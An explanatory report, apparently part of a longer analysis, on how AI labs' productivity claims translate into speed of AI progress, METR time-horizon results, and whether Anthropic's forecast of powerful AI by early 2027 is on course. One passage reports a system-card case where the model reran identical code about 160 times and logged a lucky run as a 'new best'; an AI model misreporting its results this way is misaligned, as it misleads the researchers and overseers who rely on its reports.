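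With 100 projects, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way, so a result of 70% would be a clear success and 30% a clear failure. People also fail at many research projects, so OpenAI would need a similar set of human projects for comparison.

Such a trial would be expensive, and OpenAI might not want to let outsiders see its research. But publishing a definition now, including which results would count as failure, would cost almost nothing. Even if OpenAI then graded itself again, outsiders could compare its evidence with a standard it had set before it knew the result.

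## What does a claimed productivity gain say about the speed of AI progress?

Whether or not OpenAI's agents count as interns, their effect on timelines depends on how much they speed up research. Labs rarely publish a direct measure of this speedup. They publish figures for how productive their staff feel or how much code they write, and readers have to guess how much faster AI is improving as a result.

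Anthropic has published two figures on productivity gains. In April 2026, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported a survey that asked technical staff how much more productive the model made them compared with having no AI. The answers varied widely, and their geometric mean was "on the order of 4×". (A geometric mean gives less weight to very large answers. For 1, 4 and 16 it is 4, while the ordinary average is 7.) Anthropic later reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

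Two outside researchers, Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Kwa, have published formulas for converting such figures into a speed-up in overall AI progress. On their main assumptions, the speed-up was probably between 1.2 and 1.8 times, not four or eight times.

### What "four times as productive" can mean

Anthropic didn't publish the survey question or say how many people answered it. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which came out the same month, Greenblatt distinguished four things that such a figure could measure:

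- Serial labour acceleration is how many times faster everyone would have to work, without AI, for the company to be as productive as it is now. It covers meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding.
- Parallel labour acceleration is how many times more staff the company would need, without AI, if the new people were as skilled and well informed as the current ones.
- Acceleration of current work is how many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI.
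- The share of work done by AI could be a percentage of hours or of lines of code. Forecasts that AI will write 90% of code are about this, and OpenAI's count of agent-workdays is a close relative.

Measures of productivity gain can differ greatly even within one company. Suppose a lab's researchers spend half of a 40-hour week coding with AI, which makes coding eight times faster but helps with nothing else. Without AI, the 20 hours of coding would have taken 160, and the whole week's work would have taken 180 hours, or 4.5 times as long. AI saved 140 hours, or 78% of the 180.

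But without AI the researchers wouldn't have written much of that code, because it wouldn't have been worth the time. The lab's serial acceleration is therefore lower, about 2.8 times by a formula explained below. Matching that by hiring might take six times as many people, if doubling the staff is only as useful as making everyone 1.5 times as fast.

| What the lab could report | Figure |
|---|---|
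| Serial labour acceleration | 2.8 times |
| Parallel labour acceleration | About 6 times |
| Acceleration of current work | 4.5 times |
| Share of work done by AI, in hours of human work | 78% |

An executive could truthfully quote any of these. Anthropic's system card refers to "productivity uplift on individual tasks", which suggests staff were thinking of their current work. If so, even an accurate 4x would overstate the serial acceleration. In the lab above, speeding up researchers' current work four times would give a serial acceleration of only about 2.6.

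Greenblatt's guess for serial acceleration at Anthropic was lower still, about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. He had low confidence in these numbers, but suspected that employees who had thought carefully about the question would also give estimates closer to 1.5x than 4x. He was unhappy that Anthropic said it took the 4x figure "seriously" without explaining what it meant. The survey was almost the only direct public evidence of how much Mythos Preview was speeding up research.

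### From code to research output

Counts of merged code don't depend on vague survey questions, but code is only part of research. In a July 2026 note on METR's website, Thomas Kwa tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for serial acceleration, which he calls researcher uplift. He was giving his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagreed.

Kwa starts with a standard economic formula, the Cobb–Douglas production function:

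research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before they had AI. If they produce *M* times as much code and the same amount of other work, their output rises by a factor of *M*^β. Kwa uses *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, which was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. The uplift is then the square root of 8, or about 2.83. This is much less than 8 because the amount of thinking, discussion and writing hasn't changed.

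The formula makes a specific assumption about how easily extra code can substitute for other work. Economists describe this with a number called the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in the Cobb–Douglas case. Below 1, the two kinds of work are complements, so extra code is of little use without more thinking to go with it. Above 1, they are substitutes, and researchers can replace careful thought with brute-force coding. Kwa tried a range of values, assuming that researchers divide their time in the most productive way:

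| Elasticity of substitution | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes whether code and other work are complements or substitutes, because two effects offset each other. If they are complements, researchers use the time AI saves them to do more of the other work. They now spend only about a third as long on coding, so they must be coding 23 times faster to produce eight times as much code. The extra code isn't very valuable, but they gain a lot of valuable time for other work. If the two are substitutes, researchers spend most of the week coding, so a much smaller speed-up explains the same amount of code. AI saves them less time in this case, but each extra line of code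 is worth more.

This result is partly luck. For elasticities near 1, the uplift's sensitivity to the elasticity is proportional to (ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*, which is zero when *M* is about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure of 8 happens to be close to that. The figure of more than 45 times in the company's November prospectus is much harder to interpret, because with *M* = 45, Kwa's equations give an uplift of 3.7 if the elasticity is 0.5, 6.7 if it is 1 and 12.2 if it is 2. Outsiders can therefore learn less from the larger figure unless they also know how Anthropic's engineers now spend their time.

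The uplift also depends heavily on the share of time researchers spent coding before they had coding agents. With *M* at 8, the uplift is 1.87 if that share was 30% and 4.29 if it was 70%. Kwa acknowledged that he was very uncertain about that share. Anthropic could narrow the range considerably by publishing a breakdown of how its researchers spent their time before and after they had the agents.

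### What is the extra code worth?

A line of code written in 2026 was probably less useful than one written before 2025, because AI speeds up routine, low-stakes coding more than coding where mistakes have serious consequences. The calculation so far treats those lines as equally useful. When Kwa allowed for the difference, his estimate fell to between 2.33 and 2.66.

AI models may also write more lines to do the same job. In an early-2025 METR trial, ten developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa used the central estimate of 1.83, which he called "sketchy", to reduce Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. Together with the correction for low-stakes code, that puts the uplift between 1.84 and 2.08.

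Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the baseline. Code per person then rose to 5.8 times the baseline in early 2026 and 8 times in the spring. The switch from human to AI authors can't explain most of that later rise unless newer models are far wordier than older ones, and his impression was that they weren't.

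Code that works but has little value is the hardest thing to correct for. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a project's entire statistical method for one quick check, which nobody would have done by hand. He thinks such code may be only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. People may also produce too much of it because coding with AI is fun. His colleague Nate Rush suggested that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times. The uplift would then be about 1.6.

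However, the calculation counts only AI's help with code. If AI also made other work 1.3 times faster, the original 2.83 would rise to 3.22. Kwa settled on a central estimate of about 2.5. Rush's objection is still hard to dismiss, because nobody has published a measurement of what the extra code at Anthropic is worth.

Evidence from other companies suggests that much of the gain is lost between writing code and finishing a product. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose more than software output. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review, in which other programmers check changes before accepting them. Reviews took longer, and more of the changes needed revision. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* likewise describes developers who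 wrote much more code with AI without a matching increase in new software releases.

Anthropic's eightfold figure counts merged code, so it excludes code still in review. But a company can merge more code by reviewing it less carefully, and the total wouldn't show whether this had happened.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If they work four times faster but have no more chips, they will have more ideas than they can test. Redwood Research published Greenblatt's formula for this:

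research speed = (labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

Labour here means serial labour acceleration. If labour and computing power both rise fourfold, research goes four times as fast, but if only labour does, research goes about 2.14 times as fast (4^0.55).

AI progress also depends on larger training runs, which don't speed up just because researchers do. Greenblatt attributes about one third of progress to larger runs and two thirds to better methods, so making research 2.14 times as fast makes overall progress about 1.76 times as fast (2/3 × 2.14 + 1/3). The same calculations reduce Kwa's 2.83 to 1.77 for research speed and 1.51 for overall progress.

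Greenblatt isn't sure of the exponents, and thinks a labour exponent as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7 is somewhat plausible. The table shows the speed-up in overall progress for each, with the computing exponent adjusted to keep the sum of the two at 1.

| Serial labour acceleration | Labour exponent 0.3 | Labour exponent 0.55 | Labour exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt's guess) | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
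| 2.5 (Kwa's central estimate) | 1.21 | 1.44 | 1.60 |
| 2.83 (eight times the code, uncorrected) | 1.24 | 1.51 | 1.71 |
| 4 (the staff survey, taken literally) | 1.34 | 1.76 | 2.09 |

With the middle exponent, even a true 4x productivity gain would produce less than the doubling in the speed of AI progress that Anthropic's safety policy treats as a warning sign, though with the highest exponent it would produce more.

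Greenblatt would shorten his timelines by more than these multipliers imply. If he came to believe that serial acceleration was 4x, his median estimate for an "Automated Coder" would fall from four years away to about 1.3, and his median for AI that matches people at AI research and development would fall from five years to 2.5. If progress went from 1.18 to 1.76 times its old speed and stayed there, four years would shrink only to about 2.7.

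Almost all of the change would come from learning that AI was already much further along than he had thought. A model that could make a whole company four times as productive would have to be good at many things, so it would probably be close to doing the rest. A credible uplift figure is therefore useful mainly as evidence of what today's models can do, especially models that outsiders can't test.

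### How much uplift would double the pace?

Anthropic's system card argued that a 4x uplift was far too small to double overall progress, which it estimated would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger", or about 40x. Greenblatt's formula gives about 5.3x, and he understood that the AI Futures Project's model would require around 8x. Kwa's note mentions 3.5x, but that is for doubling research speed alone. A company whose staff are really four times as productive is still far from the warning level if Anthropic is right, but might need only one more good model to reach it if Greenblatt is.

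Anthropic hasn't published its calculation, so it is hard to tell where the difference comes from. It may give much more weight to computing power than Greenblatt does. His formula gives 40x only if the labour exponent is about 0.25, which is below the lowest value he considers plausible.

Anthropic may also be allowing for diminishing returns, where the same research effort yields less as good ideas get harder to find. The system card mentions them, but Greenblatt deliberately leaves them out because he is estimating the immediate effect of faster work.

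A third explanation is that Anthropic meant survey answers rather than serial acceleration. If a survey answer of 4x corresponds to a true acceleration of 1.5x, an answer of 40x might correspond to something like 5x. Greenblatt said that this would be a fair claim, but that Anthropic should say so if that's what it meant. The ambiguity is more worrying here than it would be in a press release, because Anthropic used the figure to support a conclusion about safety.

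### Can staff tell how much AI helps them?

In the early-2025 trial, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do on their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Afterwards the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but their tasks had taken 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer (METR, 2026).

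That finding of a slowdown is out of date. METR began a second study in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, although both confidence intervals included no effect.

METR thinks these figures are probably too low, because the people who gained most were the least willing to take part. Some developers refused to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without, the kind that would have shown the largest gains. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't measure time reliably when people ran several agents at once.

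METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is a substantial gain from one model to a later one, and it doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of their own productivity. But it comes from a small pilot with a single task whose results are easy to measure, and it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

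Better questions would make staff surveys more useful. In a May review, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, about Claude Opus 4.6, for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the survey.

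A separate survey in the Mythos Preview system card had just 18 respondents. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought there was a 50% chance that it could with three more months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic didn't discuss the question with the respondents this time, but suspected that doing so would lower these numbers, as it had for the previous model.

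By October 2026, staff were reporting much larger gains. In informal Slack polls described by Brinsa, their average answer was that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Its own estimate was far lower, at roughly a doubling in the speed of progress.

METR's estimate is uncertain too. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

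Still, the two October figures allow a rough test of the formulas. If progress had doubled in speed and AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration, as METR guessed, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, that would require a serial acceleration of about 4.2x. Staff who said 12x were probably exaggerating by this measure, or answering a different question. But Anthropic's claim in April also looks too reassuring, because on these figures AI had nearly doubled the speed of progress when staff were reporting 12x, not 40x. The comparison is crude, partly because METR's baseline period includes months when Anthropic's researchers already had useful AI.

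AI's contribution would be smaller if Anthropic had also given its researchers much more computing power. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but researchers also use computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab with faster researchers has a strong incentive to buy them more chips. Using Greenblatt's formula, he calculates that accounting for the extra chips cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. AI alone would then have made progress at most 1.5 times as fast, which corresponds to a serial acceleration of no more than about 2.8. Arguably, AI still deserves some credit for the extra chips if Anthropic bought them because its researchers had become faster.

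Anthropic was candid about another kind of exaggeration. In their first weeks using Mythos Preview, some staff claimed that it had made major research contributions on its own. The company followed up each claim and wrote in the system card that the contribution was real, but "smaller or differently shaped than initially understood". Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. In other cases, it became less clear who deserved the credit once Anthropic looked at the project's full history.

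The system card also describes a case in which the model made its own results look better than they were. After optimising a piece of code, it ran about 160 more experiments, repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement, and recorded one unusually fast run as a "new best". A researcher who read only the final number would have reported an improvement that didn't exist.

This is some of the best evidence in the system card, because Anthropic compared what people had believed with what had happened. But the company acknowledged that it had mostly checked claims of success. Checking such claims is more likely to lower them than to raise them, and this method would miss any contribution that staff had overlooked or credited to a colleague. Checking a random sample of finished projects would catch both kinds of mistake.

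## Is Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 on course?

In March 2025, Anthropic forecast powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, the boldest official forecast from any frontier lab. Estimates of how much AI speeds up research bear on whether that forecast is on course. As of December 2026, it has not come true, but the window is still open. AI has advanced faster this year than most outside forecasters expected, but it is still a long way from doing the months-long tasks it would be able to do by now if the forecast were on course.

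### What did Anthropic forecast?

Anthropic has worded the forecast in several ways, which imply quite different probabilities. The firmest version, "we expect", was in the web post announcing its letter to the White House. The post attributed the forecast to Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, but as Redwood Research pointed out, the essay says only that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" and could also take much longer.

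In his November 2025 analysis for Redwood, Ryan Greenblatt suggested rough probabilities for the letter and the web post. The other probabilities in this table are inferences from the wording.

| Date and source | Wording | Implied chance by mid-2027 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Amodei's essay | "Could come as early as 2026" | Unclear, but below 50% |
| March 2025, Anthropic's letter | "Could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Perhaps 25% or more |
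| March 2025, Anthropic's web post | "We expect" it in late 2026 or early 2027 | Over 50% |
| March 2025, Amodei at the Council on Foreign Relations | Another two or three years, "maybe four" | Low, since the range starts in March 2027 |
| February 2026, Amodei to Dwarkesh Patel | Possible within one to two years | Below 50% |
| May 2026, Clark | At least 60% that AI fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 | About 25%, for that event |

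The letter also said that powerful AI "will be built" before January 2029, which Greenblatt took to mean a chance of about 80%. The figure for Jack Clark comes from taking his 60% chance of AI that can train its successor without help and spreading it evenly over the period from June 2026 to December 2028. Such AI would probably arrive before powerful AI, so his chance of powerful AI by mid-2027 should be lower than that figure.

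Whether the date has moved depends on which version counts as the forecast. Clark confirmed in September 2025 that something like the official forecast was still Anthropic's view. By February 2026 Amodei was giving a range that began in early 2027 and ran into 2028. That is a delay of up to a year compared with the web post, but it fits what Amodei had said at the Council on Foreign Relations, so his own view may hardly have changed.

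Neither Amodei nor Clark appears to have publicly acknowledged that the official forecast was firmer than their later statements, though a short correction to the web post would have been enough. Greenblatt had asked for this kind of openness and for intermediate predictions. Amodei's remarks about code were the only intermediate predictions Anthropic supplied.

Anthropic's most recent statements suggest growing confidence, though they don't give a new date. The company told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR. Cotra thought Anthropic had already met this threshold, which is a much lower bar than powerful AI.

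### Turning the forecast into a schedule

One can judge a forecast before its deadline by deciding what would count as success, working out what would have to happen first, and checking whether those things are happening on time.

Greenblatt's July 2027 test covers AI research, other remote research and remote white-collar jobs. He reads "early 2027" as the first four months of the year, so July is a generous deadline. Unreleased models count too. He expected AI research to be the easiest of the three to judge, at least for people who work at the labs, because labs will automate their own research as fast as they can, while other companies may take a while to adopt even a very capable system.

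Greenblatt then needed a path from October 2025 to powerful AI in March 2027. Anthropic hadn't published one, so he adapted *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project that describes month by month how AI might automate its own research. In that scenario, AI reaches roughly Anthropic's definition of powerful AI in September 2027. Greenblatt thought that real progress by October 2025 matched the scenario's June 2025, 27 months before that point. Anthropic's date left only 17 months, so he shortened every remaining interval to about 60% of its length.

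For example, in the scenario, AI matches the best human programmers six months before powerful AI arrives. Scaled to 60%, that gap is about three and a half months, so AI would have to fully automate research engineering by about December 2026. Greenblatt filled in the earlier milestones by judgment, assuming that progress would gradually speed up.

The milestones are Greenblatt's guess at what Anthropic must have expected, and Anthropic never endorsed them. But anyone who defends the early 2027 date has to accept similar ones, unless they expect a sudden breakthrough rather than fairly smooth progress.

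### What happened in 2026

In this table, the speed-ups are for research engineers, and each task length is the time a competent engineer at the company would need without special knowledge of the project.

| Due | Milestone | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Engineers 1.8 times as fast; AI completes most day-long tasks | Greenblatt's guess for Anthropic in April was 1.75 times; the best model had a 12-hour horizon on METR's tests | Roughly met |
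| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast; most two-week tasks | Kwa's central estimate was 2.5 times for researchers generally; no evidence of two-week tasks on typical company work | Speed-up close, task length missed |
| September 2026 | 5 times as fast; most tasks of many months and 90% of those of a few weeks | Estimates of the speed-up range from under 3 to about 10 times; public models had horizons of up to 27 hours in November | Speed-up possibly met, task length missed |
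| October–November 2026 | Huge new programs that are easy to check, such as a rewritten Rust compiler | By spring, AI had done 3 to 12 months of useful work on each of two such projects | Mostly met, early |
| December 2026 | AI automates practically all research engineering | In October OpenAI's agents completed 35% of its 4–8 hour tasks unaided | Very unlikely to be met |
| February 2027 | AI automates practically all AI research | | Not yet due |
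| March 2027 | Powerful AI | | Not yet due |

Anthropic's researchers may have sped up nearly as much as the schedule required. Estimates of the speed-up range from under 3 times to about 10 times. Cotra reached the high estimate by working backwards from METR's finding that Anthropic's overall progress had roughly doubled in speed. The low estimate attributes more of that progress to extra computing power. Both estimates cover all research work, and the speed-up for engineering alone is probably larger.

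Greenblatt predicted much slower progress. He expected December 2026 to roughly match the March 2026 milestone, with engineers working 1.75 times as fast and AI usually completing tasks of nearly a day. Anthropic's apparent view of engineers' speed has been more accurate than his.

The October–November milestone was the biggest surprise. In April 2026 Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* described Greenblatt's attempts to have AI complete software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years. One of the resulting programs matched or beat a large commercial program in some respects, though it had bugs and lacked some features. Claude had also written a C compiler almost entirely by itself. Greenblatt estimated that AI already had a time horizon of a month to several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.

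Such tasks suit AI because it can write its own tests, run them, and keep fixing whatever fails, so it can usually recover from a bad decision. Most AI research is different because experiments can be very expensive, and someone has to choose good ones and interpret the results. When Greenblatt gave the same system a difficult AI research task, it made only between a few days' and just over a week's progress, mainly because it was poor at finding and choosing ideas.

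Progress on ordinary engineering work fell well behind the schedule after March. Greenblatt put the time horizon for tasks inside a lab at 1.5 hours in October 2025. The schedule required that horizon to reach a day by March, two weeks by June and, say, four months by September, which means doubling about once a month from March onwards. Nobody has published evidence of growth close to that rate.

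### How far does a 27-hour horizon go?

The best outside measurements come from METR's report of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR found that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours.

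A year earlier, Greenblatt had extrapolated METR's trend to a time horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026. The actual figure is already two-thirds higher, so progress has been faster than the trend. But the September milestone was a horizon of several months, or at least 500 working hours. Unreleased models probably have longer horizons than public ones, though even a four-month lead would only about double the figure.

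If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach about 110 hours, or nearly three working weeks, by the end of June 2027. They won't reach four working months until spring 2028. So Anthropic's forecast can come true only if progress speeds up a great deal in the next few months, or if powerful AI doesn't require horizons that long.

Reliability makes the gap wider. METR (2026) calculates the task length that a model completes with probability *p* as

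horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Greenblatt's extrapolation gave 16 hours at 50% and 3 hours at 80%, which implies a β of about 0.83. A model with those figures would complete 90% of tasks only if they took people about an hour. To complete 90% of two-week tasks, it would need a 50% horizon of more than six months. That is why a schedule that relies on AI to finish weeks of work dependably needs such enormous horizons.

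The 27 hours and the 16 hours aren't strictly comparable, because METR has changed its tasks. In January 2026 it introduced an expanded set and noted that the trend was "somewhat sensitive to task composition" (METR, 2026). People had been timed completing only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and METR had estimated times for the rest. In November it added even longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

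These changes were necessary because the older tasks had become too easy. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's latest figure is 27 hours, so her first prediction now looks quite good.

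Two outside analyses suggest that the measured growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a measured horizon of 27 hours could really be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, and even 62 hours is only about a week and a half of work.

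Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time a person needs to complete it. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. AI's rapid progress from 2 to 30 minutes is therefore weak evidence of how hard the later steps will be. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length, which makes the recent trend more trustworthy than the older one.

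### From tests to work inside a lab

METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, which comes with vague instructions and large, unfamiliar codebases. To account for this, Greenblatt halved METR's horizons in November 2025, and in April he thought they should be divided by two or three. That would reduce 27 hours to between 9 and 14.

Evidence from OpenAI suggests that even this is too generous. In October, its agents completed 46% of 2–4 hour tasks unaided, so the length of task they could complete half the time on OpenAI's own work was probably under three hours. Researchers may sometimes have stepped in when the agent would have succeeded anyway, but this probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

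In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) made the same comparison at an 80% success rate. His figures imply horizons of about 12 minutes on OpenAI's internal work and 9 minutes on Google's. Estimates derived from METR's data for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam concluded that forecasts of imminent superintelligence rest on the wrong charts.

Naam's 80% figures probably exaggerate the problem. If more than a fifth of real requests are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, no agent can reach 80% success at any task length. He also had little data from Anthropic, whose models may be better at this kind of work. He reasonably blamed Anthropic for the lack of data, because OpenAI and Google had published more detailed figures.

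Models are also weak at judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, but powerful AI would have to match Nobel Prize winners at both choosing and solving problems.

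### Why the trend could be too slow

Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, mainly because it would require progress far above the trend. He also replied to several arguments for expecting such progress, but only some of his replies have held up.

One argument was that AI would speed up its own development well before it could do all the work. Greenblatt answered that engineers would first have to become enormously more productive, since making them 10 times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt later expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Bot Mutiny reported that METR's estimate for Anthropic was about 2, though it covers only well-specified tasks and METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Even with those caveats, this is the part of Greenblatt's case that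 has held up worst.

Another argument was that each doubling of the time horizon would be easier than the last. Someone who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, because they already know how to notice mistakes and recover from them. Greenblatt accepted that this might happen eventually, but to meet Anthropic's date it would have had to start within about two doublings. In April he wrote that it had already happened for software that is easy to check, sooner than he had expected. Results on METR's broader tasks don't yet show such a dramatic change.

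A breakthrough could also have broken the trend. Greenblatt thought that AI had a breakthrough that large about once a decade, and that the trend already included smaller ones. The unexplained advance behind Claude Mythos Preview may have been one of the smaller ones, since it raised Anthropic's results sharply without making months-long tasks routine. Greenblatt also thought that if labs soon learned to use much more reinforcement learning, the gains would mostly keep the trend going.

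He had the most sympathy for people who distrusted the trend altogether. AI could barely do multi-step programming tasks in mid-2024 and was fairly good at them by late 2025, so another 18 months might be enough to automate engineering. He therefore gave a 15% chance that AI would make engineers at AI companies more than 10 times as productive by the end of 2026. If Cotra's estimate is right, that may have happened.

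But even full automation of engineering wouldn't be powerful AI. Greenblatt thought closing the remaining gap could take from almost no time to about four years. METR compares models with good engineers, not the best ones, and AI has often taken over a year to go from beating typical professionals to beating all of them. Labs may also have to fix many small weaknesses before they can do without people. OpenAI's data and METR's judgment tasks both support this part of his argument.

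The AI Futures Project now expects the gap to close quickly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues estimated that AI alone was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. That is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the scenario that Greenblatt had compressed. Moving the scenario's date for powerful AI five months earlier gives April 2027, which would make Anthropic's forecast almost exactly right.

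That calculation treats a lead on one measure as a lead on all of them, an assumption the group itself didn't make. If nobody deliberately slows down, the group expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a lab would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones. Most of its simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, although its full model, adjusted to fit METR's findings, gave February 2027. The group put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. Powerful AI by July 2027 is presumably less likely than that.

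The group's record is a reason for some caution. In August, even its most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November. After such a large error, the model needs repair, and the group said it hadn't yet worked out what was wrong with it.

### How Greenblatt's view has changed

Greenblatt's timelines have shortened but are still longer than Anthropic's. In April, after several new models beat his expectations, he raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He also admitted that his November predictions had clearly erred in assuming that time horizons on easy-to-check software tasks would be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks. By April he thought the ratio was around 20, and possibly well over 100.

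He handled his mistake better than Anthropic, which has stayed silent about the wording of its forecast, though he had much less to lose by admitting a mistake. He also admitted it early enough to be useful. METR's findings about Anthropic came after his new estimate and would probably raise it further.

In November 2025 he had also said that if AI met the June 2026 milestones, he would put the chance of powerful AI at 15% by early 2027, 25% by mid-2028 and 50% by the start of 2031. AI only partly met those milestones, which by his own rule suggests a figure between 6% and 15% for early 2027. METR's report is a reason to go higher, and the little time left is a reason to go lower. About 10% seems reasonable, so the forecast is likely to fail, though that is far from certain.

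Anthropic doesn't plan to start pretraining its next model until January. For the forecast to come true, either that model would have to become powerful AI within six months of the start of pretraining, or Anthropic would have to reach powerful AI by further training its existing models. The six-week delay wouldn't be much of an excuse for missing the forecast, because Lifland expected it to slow progress only slightly. But a much longer pause across the industry could make the forecast fail even if Anthropic had been right about how fast AI could advance.

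If the forecast is still on course, the next sign is due in February 2027, when AI should be able to carry on Anthropic's research with practically no human help. Outsiders may not see this directly while the company is holding back its new models. But Anthropic's researchers would know, and so would any auditors with the access METR had in the autumn.

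## Can laws and outside auditors make labs' statements more reliable?

If AI takes over nearly all of Anthropic's research by February 2027, outsiders may learn of it only from legally required documents or from auditors the company lets in. Verified claims are more informative than unverified ones, but each kind of check covers only some of what labs say. Most AI-specific rules cover AI's dangers and what labs do about them, not how soon a lab expects AGI.

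| Mechanism | Statements it covers | Who checks | Cost of a false statement | Use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk, and whether a lab follows its own safety framework | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January; apparently no penalties |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | State attorney general and a new state office | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
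| EU AI Act and code of practice | Risk reports to the European Commission, including some forecasts | The Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines possible since August; apparently none |
| US securities law | Anything important to investors | Courts, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), underwriters and accountants | Damages, fines and sometimes prison | Often used, including against AI companies |
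| Reviews such as METR's | Whatever the lab agrees to open up | The reviewer | Reputation only | Several in 2026 |
| White House accord | Internal safety controls | Auditors the lab hires | Reputation only | Auditors due by 31 December |

### What SB 53 covers

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. FPF's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a company's compliance with its own safety framework, according to the law firm DWT (2025). It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage (California, 2025).

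The law exempts statements made in good faith, but only if they were reasonable under the circumstances. A research director who sincerely repeated a success rate from a faulty AI grader might therefore have to explain why nobody had checked the grader.

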